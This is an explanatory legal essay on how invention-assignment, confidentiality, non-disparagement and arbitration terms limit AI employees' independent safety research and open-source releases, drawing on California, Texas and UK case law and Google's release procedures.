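# How IP assignment and employment agreements constrain independent safety work by AI staff

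## What AI staff sign and what it restricts

Employment contracts at AI companies usually give the employer the rights to what an employee invents or writes, and require the employee to keep company information confidential. Some also forbid criticism of the company, and company rules often require permission for outside work. These terms affect independent safety work, meaning safety research, tools or public comment that an AI employee produces outside assigned duties or after leaving. Several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California and Google DeepMind has its in London, so California, English and US federal law govern many of the disputes.

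Suppose a researcher at an AI company in San Francisco spends her weekends writing an evaluation tool that tests whether a language model hides its mistakes from the user. She writes it on her own laptop and wants to release it free, with the source code. She has also drafted an essay arguing that her employer rushes its safety testing. Whether she can publish either one depends on several documents, most of which she accepted on or before her first day.

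### The paperwork

The offer letter came first. A template from the law firm Orrick makes the job "at will" and makes signing the company's confidentiality and invention agreement a condition of getting it. At-will employment means, in the wording of OpenAgreements' *Employment Offer Letter*, a free template, that either side may end the job at any time, "with or without cause". This is the default in nearly every US state. (British law is stricter: after a qualifying period, an employer needs a fair reason.)

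For the researcher, this may matter more than any of the clauses below. The company can dismiss her without showing that her essay broke a promise, unless a specific law forbids it. Whistleblower laws, for example, ban retaliation (dismissal or other harm) over a protected disclosure, which is a report that the law shields because of its content and recipient. In *Kim v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a complaint filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, former engineer Devin Kim alleges that Elon Musk's company xAI fired him in September 2025 for pressing safety concerns.

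The **invention assignment clause** transfers to the employer the rights in what an employee invents or writes. The International Bar Association's *Navigating post-employment patent assignment agreements and the burden of proof* reproduces one that an engineer signed at the chipmaker Qualcomm. It covered even inventions made outside working hours if they resulted from the job, drew on company equipment or trade secrets, or were "related to or coming within the scope of the Company's business". A program that tests language models is plainly related to the business of a company that sells them, so under that wording the company would own it even if an employee wrote it on weekends on a personal laptop. State law might protect the employee, since California and several other states exempt some inventions that employees make on their own time.

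She may also have to tell her employer about the tool before anyone has worked out who owns it. ELInfoNet's *Confidentiality & Invention-Assignment Agreement*, a model form, requires employees to promptly disclose any invention that relates to the company's "actual or anticipated business". She should not expect extra pay either. Under SHRM's *Nondisclosure Information Assignments Agreement*, a standard form for US employers, the employee assigns inventions "without further compensation". The assignment clause normally covers what she makes during the job, though the transfer is permanent. Some contracts add a holdover clause, which extends the assignment to inventions she makes after she leaves.

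A **confidentiality clause** is a promise not to disclose the employer's non-public information, and a contract built on it is a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). xAI's agreement is public because the company attached it to a lawsuit against Xuechen Li, an early engineer who signed it in February 2024. The complaint, *X.AI Corp. v. Li* (2025), quotes the main terms. Confidential information includes source code, ideas, know-how and "any other non-public information" that a competitor could use to the company's disadvantage. This last category is very broad. For example, an unpublished test result in which a model fails badly is non-public, and a rival's sales team could use it.

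The confidentiality duty in xAI's agreement applies "during and after" employment. An employee may disclose or publish confidential information only if the job requires it or a company officer expressly authorises it. On leaving, the employee must return all confidential material, delete any copies on personal systems and let the company check those systems on reasonable request. Employees also agree in advance that any actual or threatened breach causes "immediate and irreparable injury", and that xAI may seek an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something) without posting a bond. The bond would normally compensate the employee if the order turned out to be wrong. A company would usually have to prove irreparable injury, so the concession makes an injunction easier to obtain, although a judge can still examine whether the injury is irreparable.

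Li's case shows how quickly a court can act on these terms. xAI alleged that he copied its files to a personal account three days before resigning, when he already had an offer from OpenAI, and that he later admitted it. The company sued on 28 August 2025. Five days later the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). The order gave Li three business days to surrender his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days of forensic examination. It also barred him from generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that its information was deleted. The order was temporary and covered only devices and accounts that he had created or used since joining xAI. The researcher's critical essay is very different from copying files before joining a rival, but it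 would fall under the same kind of clause if it drew on internal results.

A **non-disparagement clause** is a promise not to criticise the company, even if the criticism is true and reveals no secret. A current employee may not have signed one yet, because companies often introduce them in severance or exit papers. Some come with a promise to keep the clause itself secret. In a 2024 online thread started by McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, one signatory wrote that their agreement had explicitly barred them from discussing its existence or terms, and that the company had since released them from it. When the clause is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a former employee has no complaints or is not allowed to voice them.

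Her company's **outside-activity policy** sets out what other work, paid or unpaid, she may do and what needs approval. It is usually separate from the contract, but it still binds her because offer letters like the one from OpenAgreements require employees to follow written company policies. She might therefore need permission to release the tool even if the company has no claim to own it. The policy normally stops applying when she leaves.

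**Equity** can also constrain staff. Vested equity is company shares or units that an employee has already earned. At a private company, she cannot sell them on a stock exchange and may need the company's help to find a buyer. xAI says it arranged sales of roughly $7 million of Li's shares in the summer of 2025. An employee who needs her employer's help to sell that much equity has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever her contract says. A contract can also explicitly make keeping equity depend on compliance, as OpenAI (2024) did with a release that allowed it to recover equity from departing staff who broke the release's terms.

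The last document covers disputes between her and the company. **Arbitration** resolves disputes privately, as agreed in the contract, instead of in a public court. OpenAI's *Arbitration Agreement* applies from the moment someone submits a job application and continues after the job ends. A single arbitrator, with no jury, decides claims about trade secrets, retaliation and whistleblowing, among many others. Each side may question three fact witnesses under oath and send ten written questions, unless the arbitrator allows more. Employees cannot bring their claims together, and an award to one employee is not binding in another's case.

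Some terms of the agreement favour the employee. OpenAI pays the arbitrator's fees, and the agreement does not stop anyone from reporting to a government agency. Either side may ask a court for a temporary injunction while the arbitration is pending. I expect that exception to help the company more often in a dispute over publication, since the company is the side trying to stop publication.

### Ownership, secrecy and criticism

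These restrictions have three different legal bases, which are easily confused: ownership of a work, secrecy of information, and a promise not to criticise. Each needs to be considered separately, because a researcher can be safe on one and still lose on another.

Ownership comes mainly from patent and copyright law. A patent lets its holder stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for 20 years from filing. In the US the right belongs first to the inventor, which is why employers want an assignment. Copyright arises automatically and protects the text of a program or essay, but not the ideas in it. When an employee writes something within the scope of the job, it is a work made for hire, and the employer owns the copyright from the start without an assignment. If the company owns a researcher's tool, she cannot validly release it under an open-source licence, even if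 the code reveals nothing secret and makes the company look good.

A trade secret is information that has value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It needs no registration and lasts as long as the information stays secret. Confidentiality clauses often go further and cover non-public information that might not meet this test. Owning the copyright in a text is no defence to disclosing confidential information in it, so a researcher could be liable for one paragraph of internal test results in an essay she owns.

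A company's power to keep information secret has limits. The SHRM form lets employees use general skills and knowledge after they leave, and it includes a notice of immunity for disclosing a trade secret to the government in confidence. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI for the second time. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported the judge's holding that asking a new hire to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. These limits do little for the essay, though, and the immunity does not cover disclosure to the public.

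A promise not to criticise applies regardless of who owns the work or whether the information is confidential. A researcher who has signed one could break it with a critical essay that is accurate and uses only published documents.

### Why companies want these terms

The companies have good reasons for much of this, and the most obvious is theft. xAI says it has invested billions of dollars in its technology and that the files Li took could save a competitor billions of dollars and years of engineering. It also names foreign entities among those who could exploit them. People who want more outside scrutiny of AI companies share the worry. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* for independent checks on whether companies keep their safety commitments, but they warn that theft of model weights (the learned numbers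 that make up a trained model) threatens national security. They give a similar warning about unwritten knowledge of how a company develops its models. Such knowledge can leak through a conversation or a blog post, so a rule that protected only files would miss much of it.

Trade secret law also gives companies a reason to write broad contracts. Information counts as a trade secret only if the owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so a company that let staff publish whatever they judged harmless would weaken its case against anyone who stole its secrets. xAI attached several employee agreements to its amended complaint against OpenAI to show such measures, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *xAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*. California gives companies another reason because it voids non-compete clauses in employment, as Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains.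 A company there generally cannot stop a researcher from moving to a rival, so it has to rely mostly on secrecy and ownership clauses.

Some safety findings are also dangerous to publish. A set of prompts that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is useful to a safety team and, for the same reason, to an attacker. A researcher may also be wrongly confident that her tool is harmless, perhaps because she doesn't know about a weakness another team has found. Review before release is a sensible precaution against such mistakes.

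Finally, investors need clear title, meaning certainty about who owns the code and patents they are paying for. The Qualcomm clause quoted earlier led to a dispute over title. When Headwater asserted patents against Samsung, Samsung replied that they belonged to Qualcomm, because the inventor had signed that clause when he worked there. Investors in AI companies have good reason to ask about such disputes, and there will soon be more of these investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, is a step towards selling its shares to the public.

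### The cost of silence

That same filing also helps explain why the restrictions worry people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If a company's own lawyers think that is worth disclosing, outsiders have a strong interest in hearing from the people who run the tests. But those people's contracts may leave them less free than others to describe the risks they know best.

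Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the staff who carry out a company's safety framework (its policy for managing severe risks) and nearly everyone else, including the public, governments, and even the company's senior management and board. They list self-censorship by employees as an obstacle even to formal outside reviews, where the company has invited the questions. They also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with upper management, so at least some of this knowledge comes out when there is a safe way to share it.

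In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, written around 2019, the legal scholar Katyal argues more broadly that intellectual property protections can keep algorithms from scrutiny and so shield the harm they do. She counts Christopher Wylie among the few technology whistleblowers who have risked liability for breaking non-disclosure agreements. Wylie revealed how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested Facebook profiles, and the disclosures set off federal inquiries.

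I think the business case is strong for keeping model weights, methods and hazardous findings secret. It is also strong for settling who owns the weekend tool, although a company that owns a tool can still agree to release it. The case is much weaker for banning criticism based on public facts, where the company is mostly protecting its reputation. An internal test result showing that a model is unsafe is harder to judge, because a competitor could use it and the public has good reason to want it. A confidentiality clause as broad as xAI's covers that result just as it covers source code.

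| Clause | What it restricts | How long | How the company enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention assignment | Releasing or licensing a tool that the company owns | Covers work from the period of employment, or longer with a holdover clause; the transfer is permanent | Ownership claim; demand to withdraw the tool |
| Confidentiality | Publishing non-public information, including test results | During and after employment | Injunction, damages, dismissal |
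| Non-disparagement | Criticism, even if true and based on public facts | Depends on the contract; may have no end date | Injunction, damages, sometimes loss of equity |
| Outside-activity policy | Side work without approval | During employment | Refusal of permission, discipline, dismissal |
| Equity terms | Depends on the contract; can put a price on speaking after departure | Usually while the employee holds the shares, sometimes longer | Cancellation or recovery of shares |
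| Arbitration | Taking a dispute to a public court or joining with colleagues | During and after employment | Court order sending the dispute to an arbitrator |

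## Who owns a side project: California's invention assignment law

An engineer at an AI company in San Francisco writes the code that trains the company's language models. On weekends, she uses her own laptop to build a software library that detects deceptive answers in open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and she would like to release it for free. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Board of Trustees of the Leland Stanford Junior University v. Roche Molecular* (2011) that a company does not own a person's inventions merely because it employs them. Her employer therefore relies on the invention assignment clause in her contract, and California limits what such a clause can assign to an employer.

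### What the statute protects

Under California Labor Code section 2870, an assignment clause is unenforceable to the extent that it claims a protected invention. The engineer's invention has to pass four tests to qualify:

1. She developed it entirely on her own time.
2. She used none of the employer's equipment, supplies, facilities or trade secret information.
3. It did not relate, "at the time of conception or reduction to practice", to the employer's business or to its actual or "demonstrably anticipated" research or development.
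4. It did not result from any work she did for the employer.

An invention loses the protection if it fails any one of these tests. The first version of the law, which the Legislative Intent Service reproduces in *Labor Code Section 2870* (2024), was less clear. It joined the last two tests with an "or", so an employee could argue that an invention unrelated to the business qualified even if it came out of the job. The current wording makes each a separate exception.

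If "entirely" is read literally, the engineer would lose her protection by spending one afternoon debugging during working hours. Salaried staff without fixed hours may find it hard to say which time is their own. In *Core Optical Technologies, LLC v. Nokia Corp* (2024), the Federal Circuit (the appeals court for patent cases) considered an invention that Mark Core made during doctoral research, which his employer, TRW, was helping to fund. His contract exempted what he developed entirely on his own time. The court found those words ambiguous as applied to the research and sent the case back to the trial court. The same ambiguity could arise for an AI engineer on a company-funded degree.

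Conception and reduction to practice are terms from patent law. An inventor conceives an invention when she has the complete idea for it, and reduces it to practice when she makes it work or files a patent application describing it. Because the statute mentions both dates, the company may have a claim to a slow weekend project based on its work at either one. The company might have no interest in deception research when the engineer has her idea, but have a team working on it by the time her library runs.

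California Labor Code section 2871 bars employers from making a job conditional on a clause that section 2870 voids. It allows contracts to require staff to disclose all the inventions they make during their employment, even those they own, as long as the employer receives the disclosures in confidence. The employer may also set up a process to review them. Contracts may give the US government full title to certain inventions where a federal contract requires it.

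The last of the three sections, California Labor Code section 2872, requires the employer to notify the employee in writing that the agreement does not cover inventions that fully qualify for protection. It is not clear what happens if the employer fails to do so. In *Whitewater West Industries v. Alleshouse*, a dispute over water-park rides, the trial court said the section sets no remedy, and Judge Taranto left the question open on appeal in 2020.

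Section 2872 also puts the burden of proof on the employee, which probably matters more. The engineer would have to prove that she used no company time, resources, or secrets. Dated code changes from a personal account and her own receipts for computing power would help. It would be much harder to show that she did not use confidential information she had learned at work about how models deceive.

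### Why "related to the business" covers so much

Daniel Watkins worked from 1985 to 2003 at LSI Logic, which made custom chips. In 1993, he and Narpat Bhandari started their own company to build software for simulating and testing chip designs, and they applied for a patent on it. Five years later, Watkins asked LSI to confirm that it had no claim to the patent, and LSI refused. When Bhandari later tried to enforce the patent against several firms, they took licences from LSI and asked a court to decide who owned the patent.

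In *Cadence Design Systems, Inc. v. Bhandari* (2007), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the contract had automatically transferred the invention to LSI. LSI's main business was chips, but it used this kind of software to design them, researched it and licensed it to customers. Watkins had used such software at work, and LSI already owned two of his earlier patents on it. The startup's business plan had named LSI as a target customer. The court also relied on *Cubic v. Marty* (1986), in which a California appeals court upheld an employer's claim to an electronic warfare simulator. That employer had no such product yet, but the employee had presented the simulator as a way to enhance its pilot training line.

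Bhandari's side argued that an invention should count as related only if it concerned the smallest business division in which the employee worked, which would have helped the staff of any large company. Terry Goggin, the assemblyman who wrote the bill, had wanted this reading. In a 1979 letter to fellow legislators, he warned that a conglomerate's business may be so varied that any invention relates to some part of it, however far from the employee's own division. Companies including McDonnell Douglas and Aerojet-General objected, and the Senate committee refused to accept the letter. The court in *Cadence* concluded that the legislature would have written the limit into the statute if it had wanted one.

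Goggin's worry fits a general-purpose AI company well. If a company sells one model for programming, legal research, tutoring and medical questions, it can argue that software for any of these relates to its business. Under *Cadence*, it is enough that another team works on deception, even if the training engineer's own team does not. Leading developers study deception in models and test for it before release, so they would use a detector much as LSI used chip-testing software. Building the library for open-weight models probably doesn't help the engineer much, since the same method might work on the company's own models.

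*Cadence* leaves some room to argue, because it is a trial court's decision that other courts need not follow, and LSI was not a conglomerate with unrelated businesses. If a company claimed an interest in everything, a court might worry that the exception would leave nothing of the rule.

A more recent ruling suggests the same. Markus Jakobsson, a security scientist at PayPal, wrote up two inventions in 2011, one at Thanksgiving and the other at Christmas while visiting his in-laws in Thailand. Both concerned biometric authentication, in which a device uses physical features to confirm who its user is. The patents passed to Carbyne, which sued Apple for infringement. Apple argued that PayPal was the real owner because PayPal did research on authentication.

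In *Carbyne Biometrics, LLC v. Apple Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas applied California law and ruled for Carbyne. It called Apple's argument an "overgeneralization" of PayPal's business. PayPal worked on authentication in software and on devices for taking payments, while the patents depended on hardware in the user's device. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer could argue that "AI" or "safety" describes her employer's business too generally.

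She would have a harder case than Jakobsson, though, because he had told PayPal about his outside companies before he joined and disclosed the inventions in writing while he was there. PayPal never claimed the patents, and its former chief information security officer testified that such an invention would almost certainly have been unrelated to its business. If an AI company wanted the library, its witnesses would presumably testify that it was related to the company's business. No ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply section 2870 to an AI company's staff, so *Carbyne* may be the closest guide for now.

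Informal approval may not protect an engineer. Watkins testified that LSI's human resources manager had approved his outside work in 1993, but the manager did not remember doing so. The court in *Cadence* held that the alleged approval made no difference because the contract allowed changes only in a signed document. The engineer is therefore safer with a written release. Some employers have a procedure for this; Google, for example, has a committee for waiving the company's claims.

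### What the contract has to say

Section 2870 only limits assignment clauses, so it matters only if the clause covers the library. The dispute over Bratz dolls shows how much can depend on the clause's wording.

Carter Bryant designed fashions and hair styles for collectible Barbie dolls at Mattel. In August 2000, while still employed there, he pitched the idea for Bratz to a rival, MGA, and soon showed it sketches and a crude dummy made partly from Barbie and Ken parts. His contract assigned to Mattel the "inventions" that he conceived or reduced to practice "at any time during my employment". The trial court decided that the clause clearly covered both his ideas and anything he made in his own time, and it transferred all of MGA's Bratz trademarks to Mattel.

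The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set that order aside. Chief Judge Kozinski (2010), in *MGA Entertainment, Inc., et al v. Mattel, Inc., et al*, found the contract ambiguous on both points. Its definition of inventions listed designs, know-how and computer programs but not ideas, which Mattel's contracts with some other employees did list. "At any time during my employment" could include nights and weekends, or only working hours. One employee agreed in testimony that staff owned the dolls they designed at home at night, but another said that everything she made while working for Mattel belonged to Mattel. The court ruled that a jury should have decided these questions, and in 2011 a new jury sided with MGA.

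The training engineer could argue over the meaning of vague wording like Mattel's, but many technology companies have removed these ambiguities from their agreements. The Qualcomm clause described earlier lists ideas and explicitly applies outside working hours.

The verb in the assignment clause also matters. Mark Holodniy, a researcher at Stanford, signed a contract saying he would "agree to assign" his inventions to the university. He then spent nine months learning a laboratory technique at a company called Cetus, which required him to sign a visitor's form that said "do hereby assign". Both Stanford and Roche, which had bought the relevant part of Cetus, later claimed rights in the HIV test he developed. The Federal Circuit held that the Stanford contract was only a promise to transfer rights later, whereas the visitor's form transferred them as soon as the invention existed. Roche therefore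 had a share in the patents even though Stanford's contract came first.

The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Roche on other grounds and did not review this reading of the contracts. Justice Breyer, in dissent, thought the reading made "too much of too little", and Justice Sotomayor shared the concern. Lower courts still apply it, including in *Carbyne*. If the engineer's contract says "hereby assign" and section 2870 does not protect her, the company owns the patent rights in her method without a further signature. If it says "agree to assign", she keeps legal title until she signs a transfer, though the company can sue to make her sign. She should also read any visitor's form before spending a few weekends at another organisation's lab.

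### Copyright in the code

A patent could cover the library's method of detecting deception, but copyright in the code usually matters more for an open-source release, because the licence is mainly a copyright licence. If the code is a work made for hire, it belongs to the employer unless both sides have agreed otherwise in a signed document. Section 2870 does not change this, because it restricts assignments and the employer owns such code without one.

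For software written at home, the best-known case is *Avtec v. Peiffer*, which the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states decided in 1994. Jeffrey Peiffer worked for Avtec, a company that sold computing products for the space industry. At home, on his own computer, he wrote a program that simulated satellite orbits. The court said that a work falls within the scope of the job only if the employer proves three things:

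- It is the kind of work the employer pays the employee to do.
- The employee did it substantially within the authorised hours and place of work.
- The employee did it at least partly to serve the employer.

The appeals court sent the case back for the trial judge to apply this test. The judge found that the program was the kind of work Peiffer did for Avtec, but that Peiffer had written it in his own time and for his own purposes. Peiffer kept the copyright, and the appeals court affirmed in 1995. The Ninth Circuit has since used the same three-part test, so it also matters in California.

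An employee who writes a program at home may still not own it. In *Miller v. CP Chemicals* (1992), an employee wrote a program at home to simplify calculations he did at work, and a federal court in South Carolina ruled that his employer owned it because he had written it for the employer's benefit. The training engineer should therefore be careful about using her library to make her own job easier.

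If the code falls outside the scope of the job, the company has to rely on the assignment clause, so it matters whether section 2870 covers copyright. The statute does not define "invention" or mention copyright. It uses the patent law terms "conception" and "reduction to practice", which suggests that the legislature had patents in mind. But the law aims to let employees keep what they make independently, and it would not protect programmers well if a company could take the copyright in every program they wrote at home.

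An employer's own contract can strengthen the employee's position. The contract in *Mattel* defined inventions to include computer programs and then exempted inventions that qualify under section 2870. An employee with a contract like this can argue that it exempts her program, whether or not the statute does. Caltech's patent and copyright agreement is less clear because it covers both kinds of rights, but its exemption refers only to "any invention" developed on the employee's own time. None of the rulings described here settles whether the statute itself covers copyright.

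### The weekend library, one fact at a time

On the original facts, the engineer would most likely lose, even though she used only her own time and equipment and can argue that the library did not result from her job. The library relates to the company's business and research, so a broad assignment clause would give the company any patent rights in it. Her argument is that she trains models and does not test them for deception, but the company might answer that she learned at work how training produces deceptive answers.

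She has a better chance of being the legal author of the code. It may be close to the kind of programming the company pays her for, but she wrote it at weekends and for her own reasons, as Peiffer did. But many assignment clauses also cover copyright. Even if section 2870 applies to copyright, its exception for related work would let the company claim the code along with the method. The company therefore probably owns the library under the contract. If her contract assigned only patentable inventions, she could keep the code, although the company might still have a patent claim over the method.

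If she wrote the library on a company laptop, she would lose the statute's protection even if the library had nothing to do with AI. The text makes no exception for trivial use. In *Cadence*, there was evidence that Watkins had used LSI's email and fax machines for his startup. The court said that use of company resources would have been a separate ground for assignment, but it did not need to decide the point. For copyright, the laptop would count somewhat in the company's favour but would not show that she wrote the code to serve her employer.

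Using **company model credits** is less clear. She might use free credits from work to generate thousands of deceptive answers with the company's model and test the library on them. A court could treat the credits as the employer's supplies, or the servers behind them as its facilities, but no court seems to have ruled on this. Using credits that the company also gives to the public would be easier to defend than using staff-only access. Using an unreleased model would be worse, because its answers might contain trade secret information. Paying for a public service with her own money would avoid most of these problems.

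Using an idea from an internal meeting would probably hurt her claim to the library most. If the idea was secret, she used the employer's trade secret information, and a court could also find that the library resulted from her work for the employer. Rewriting all the code at home would not fix either problem. A colleague who contributed the idea might be a joint inventor, which would give the company another way to claim the patent rights. Publishing the code could also breach her confidentiality clause.

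### Finishing it after resigning

Leaving the company before she finishes may not end all of its claims to the project. Assignment clauses commonly cover inventions that an employee conceives during the job, so the company could still claim the method if she had worked it out before she left. Code she writes after her last day is not a work made for hire for her old employer, but if the company owns the earlier version, she would need its permission to release a new version built on that code.

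A company needs a holdover clause to claim an idea that an employee has only after leaving. Such clauses can conflict with section 16600 of California's Business and Professions Code, which voids any contract to the extent that it leaves someone "restrained from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind", with a few exceptions such as the sale of a business.

The chip equipment maker Applied Materials had a one-year holdover clause. If a former employee disclosed a work-related invention within a year of leaving, or described it in a patent application in that time, the contract presumed that it was made during the job and assigned it to the company. Several former employees joined a competitor, AMEC, and Applied Materials claimed inventions in AMEC's patent applications. In *Applied Materials, Inc. v. Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment (Shanghai) Co* (2009), Judge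 Ware held the clause void. It covered inventions that former employees had made honestly after they left, without any confidential information, and it gave them no way to prove this.

Ware also refused to narrow the clause to lawful claims. If courts did that, companies could write illegally broad clauses and give up the unlawful parts only when someone sued, while most employees would obey the clauses in full. This reasoning seems right, particularly for an engineer who cannot afford a lawsuit over a free library.

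The holdover clause in the water-park case had no time limit. Richard Alleshouse designed surfing attractions for Wave Loch, and his contract covered later inventions that were "suggested by" his work or "in any way connected" to the company's existing or contemplated business. His last day was 3 August 2012. He began a notebook of ideas for his own venture the next day, and he and his business partner filed their first patent applications in October. The trial court gave the patents to Whitewater, Wave Loch's successor, but the Federal Circuit reversed.

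Taranto wrote that the clause would make it much harder for Alleshouse to work in the field he knew best, because he would have to hand over his new inventions indefinitely. Whitewater argued that section 2870 permits assignment of anything related to the business, but the court read it to cover only inventions people make while employed. Both sides accepted that Alleshouse had conceived the inventions after leaving and had used no confidential information. The court was predicting how California's highest court would rule, since neither side had cited a California appellate decision directly on the question. California has since strengthened section 16600, which now requires courts to void employment non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", as Chambers notes.

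A court can uphold a clause that presumes a former employee's invention belongs to the employer if the employee is allowed to prove otherwise. Greg Raleigh left Qualcomm in September 2008 and filed a patent application four months later. His contract presumed that any invention in a patent application filed within a year of his departure belonged to Qualcomm, unless he proved that he had conceived it and first reduced it to practice after leaving. A federal court in Texas upheld this clause under California law because it only moved the burden of proof, according to the International Bar Association. Raleigh met that burden with his own testimony and documents about what he had been working on. The judge did not require independent evidence that he had not had the idea earlier, which would be nearly impossible to produce.

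The engineer would benefit from a dated notebook that starts after her last day, but it would not allow her to use secrets from her old job. Ware noted that courts have enforced holdover clauses limited to inventions based on the employer's confidential information.

### Texas and the United Kingdom

Texas has no equivalent of section 2870, and in *Alcatel v. Brown* an employer won the rights to an idea that a programmer said he had developed in his own time. Evan Brown worked at DSC Communications, which Alcatel later bought. In 1996 he told the company that he had worked out how to convert machine code back into readable source code, though he had not written the solution down. He said he had started thinking about the problem long before he joined. DSC fired him and sued, relying on a contract that covered his ideas as well as his inventions. The trial court ruled for the company and ordered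 Brown to disclose the idea, and a Texas appeals court affirmed the judgment in 2004.

California law would have let Brown argue that he had developed the idea without company time or resources. He might still have lost, since software conversion was useful to DSC's business. The training engineer's library is likewise useful to her employer's business, so the difference between Texas and California law may be small for her. The difference would matter much more for a project with no link to AI, which an employer with a sufficiently broad contract could claim in Texas but not in California.

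In the United Kingdom, ownership of an employee's invention depends on the employee's duties. Under section 39 of the Patents Act 1977, the employer owns an invention made in the course of normal or specially assigned duties if an invention might reasonably be expected to result from them. The employer also owns an invention made in the course of duties that carry a special obligation to further the employer's interests, which mainly affects senior staff. All other inventions belong to the employee. Section 42 makes a contract term unenforceable to the extent that it reduces these rights. Under section 40, employees can claim extra compensation if an invention or its patent brings the employer an outstanding benefit.

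A training engineer at Google DeepMind in London would therefore have a better claim to her method than her counterpart in San Francisco. Her employer could not take it just because another team studies deception. The company would have to show that inventing such things was part of her own duties, or that she had the special obligation. An engineer who worked on safety evaluations would probably lose her claim.

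The law protects her code less than her inventions. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives the employer the copyright in what an employee writes "in the course of" employment, unless they agree otherwise. Section 42 protects only inventions, so a contract can also claim code she writes outside her duties. Working at home may not help much. In *Penhallurick v MD5* (2021), a digital forensics specialist argued he had written some of his software at home on his own computer. The English court still gave his employer the copyright, because writing that software was a central part of his job.

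## Releasing open-source safety tools: Google's rules and TransformerLens

An engineer can release a library she wrote on weekends, even if her employer owns it, as long as the employer agrees. Google published its internal rules for such releases in 2017. VentureBeat's *Google publishes its documentation for open sourcing technology* reported at the time that Will Norris of Google's open-source office summed up the company's default answer as "Sure, why not?"

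Suppose the engineer from the previous section works at Google and wants to put her deception-detecting library online. Google's public rules give a good idea of what she would have to do, but they may be out of date. Google tells employees to use the internal copy instead, and some public pages still contain instructions for interns in 2020.

### Getting a side project approved

Google tells staff in *Creating* that it "generally owns the IP rights" to whatever they develop during their employment, so its starting position is that it owns the library. California's section 2870 could exempt some side projects, but probably not a tool for testing language models. The four stages in Google's *Releasing Code* therefore apply to hobby projects as well as official ones.

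The engineer first has to remove confidential information from the code, including project code names, internal file paths and server addresses. She also has to remove colleagues' names and email addresses unless those colleagues have agreed to be named. Google's *Preparing For Release* warns that a deleted secret stays visible in the older versions that version control keeps. The open-source office looks mainly for licensing and legal problems and tells staff not to rely on it to catch everything else.

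She must also add a licence. The default is Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence, and she needs a specific reason to use another, such as a user community that has settled on a different one. Her source files carry a Google copyright notice.

Next, she stages the code by putting a copy where reviewers can read it. The copy usually goes in an internal code repository, although Google has been testing a process that lets low-risk projects use GitHub directly. She also runs a program that flags files with missing or unsuitable licences.

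Then she asks for approval, starting with her manager. Even tiny projects need approval, because Google does so many things that the open-source office often cannot tell what might conflict with another team's work. Google's *Getting Approval* asks the manager to decide whether the project is "okay to release", and to say yes unless there is a good reason not to. A manager who is uncomfortable deciding can pass the decision to a director or vice president.

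Other reviewers check for patent, privacy and legal problems, and for anything linked to Google's "secret sauce". They also consider whether sharing the code would help users and not only competitors. Machine learning code, models and datasets get an additional review against Google's AI Principles, so the engineer's library would need that review too.

These criteria leave a lot of room for judgement about a safety tool. A library that detects when Google's models give deceptive answers would help users, but a competitor could also use it in a sales pitch. Google says a manager might refuse a work-related project that, for example, competes with its "projects or interests" in an undesirable way. Its examples don't include embarrassment, but a manager worried about that could probably refuse on one of the listed grounds. Google also tells managers, however, that side projects often need less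 scrutiny.

Google estimates that a simple side project takes as little as 10 minutes to stage and send for review, or up to an hour if the checks find many problems. Reviews typically take a couple of days, and final approval typically comes less than a week after filing. If any item waits more than three working days, the employee can email the open-source office. Google gives no separate estimate for projects that need the AI Principles review.

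After approval, the engineer may publish a side project in her personal GitHub account, but anything "at all related to work" must go into an account that Google manages. That could easily include her library, since her job is training language models. Wherever she publishes it, she must state that it is not an officially supported Google product.

The choice of account matters mostly when she leaves. According to Google's *GitHub accounts*, the company removes departing staff from its GitHub organisations within about 12 hours. If the library was in one of those organisations, she could then fork it (copy it to her own account) and continue from there. If it was already in her personal account, she could leave it there. In either case, Google keeps the copyright in the code she wrote while employed, according to its *Accepting Contributions*.

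### Why approval matters more than ownership

Once the code is public, Google's copyright constrains the engineer less than it might seem. The Apache licence gives everyone, including her, permanent permission to use, change and redistribute the code, even commercially. It also covers patents that contributors could otherwise assert against people using their contributions. If she left Google for a safety non-profit, she could keep developing the library there, and Google could not withdraw the permission as long as she followed the licence. She would have to keep the copyright notices, and she could not sell anyone exclusive rights to Google's part of the code.

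None of this helps her before Google agrees to the release. If she uploads the library without permission, other researchers who build on it could unknowingly infringe Google's copyright. Approval is also hard to reverse, because people may have copied the code by the time a manager reconsiders.

Google lets employees publish snippets of up to 100 lines without approval and send patches (changes to existing code) of any size to most public projects without review. The engineer might therefore be able to add her detector to someone else's safety library without asking her manager, if she kept confidential information out. She should check the internal rules first, though, because *Creating* still describes patch review as mandatory.

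The patching route is closed for projects under certain licences. Google generally bars patches to projects that it cannot use itself, including those with no licence at all. The list also includes:

- the AGPL, which requires people who run a modified version as an online service to share their source code (some projects with special exceptions are allowed)
- Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use
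- most public domain dedications
- the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights

The last of these could matter for safety work, since some researchers want to stop people from using their tools to do harm. A separate committee might still allow a Google employee to contribute to a project with such a licence.

### Asking to keep the copyright

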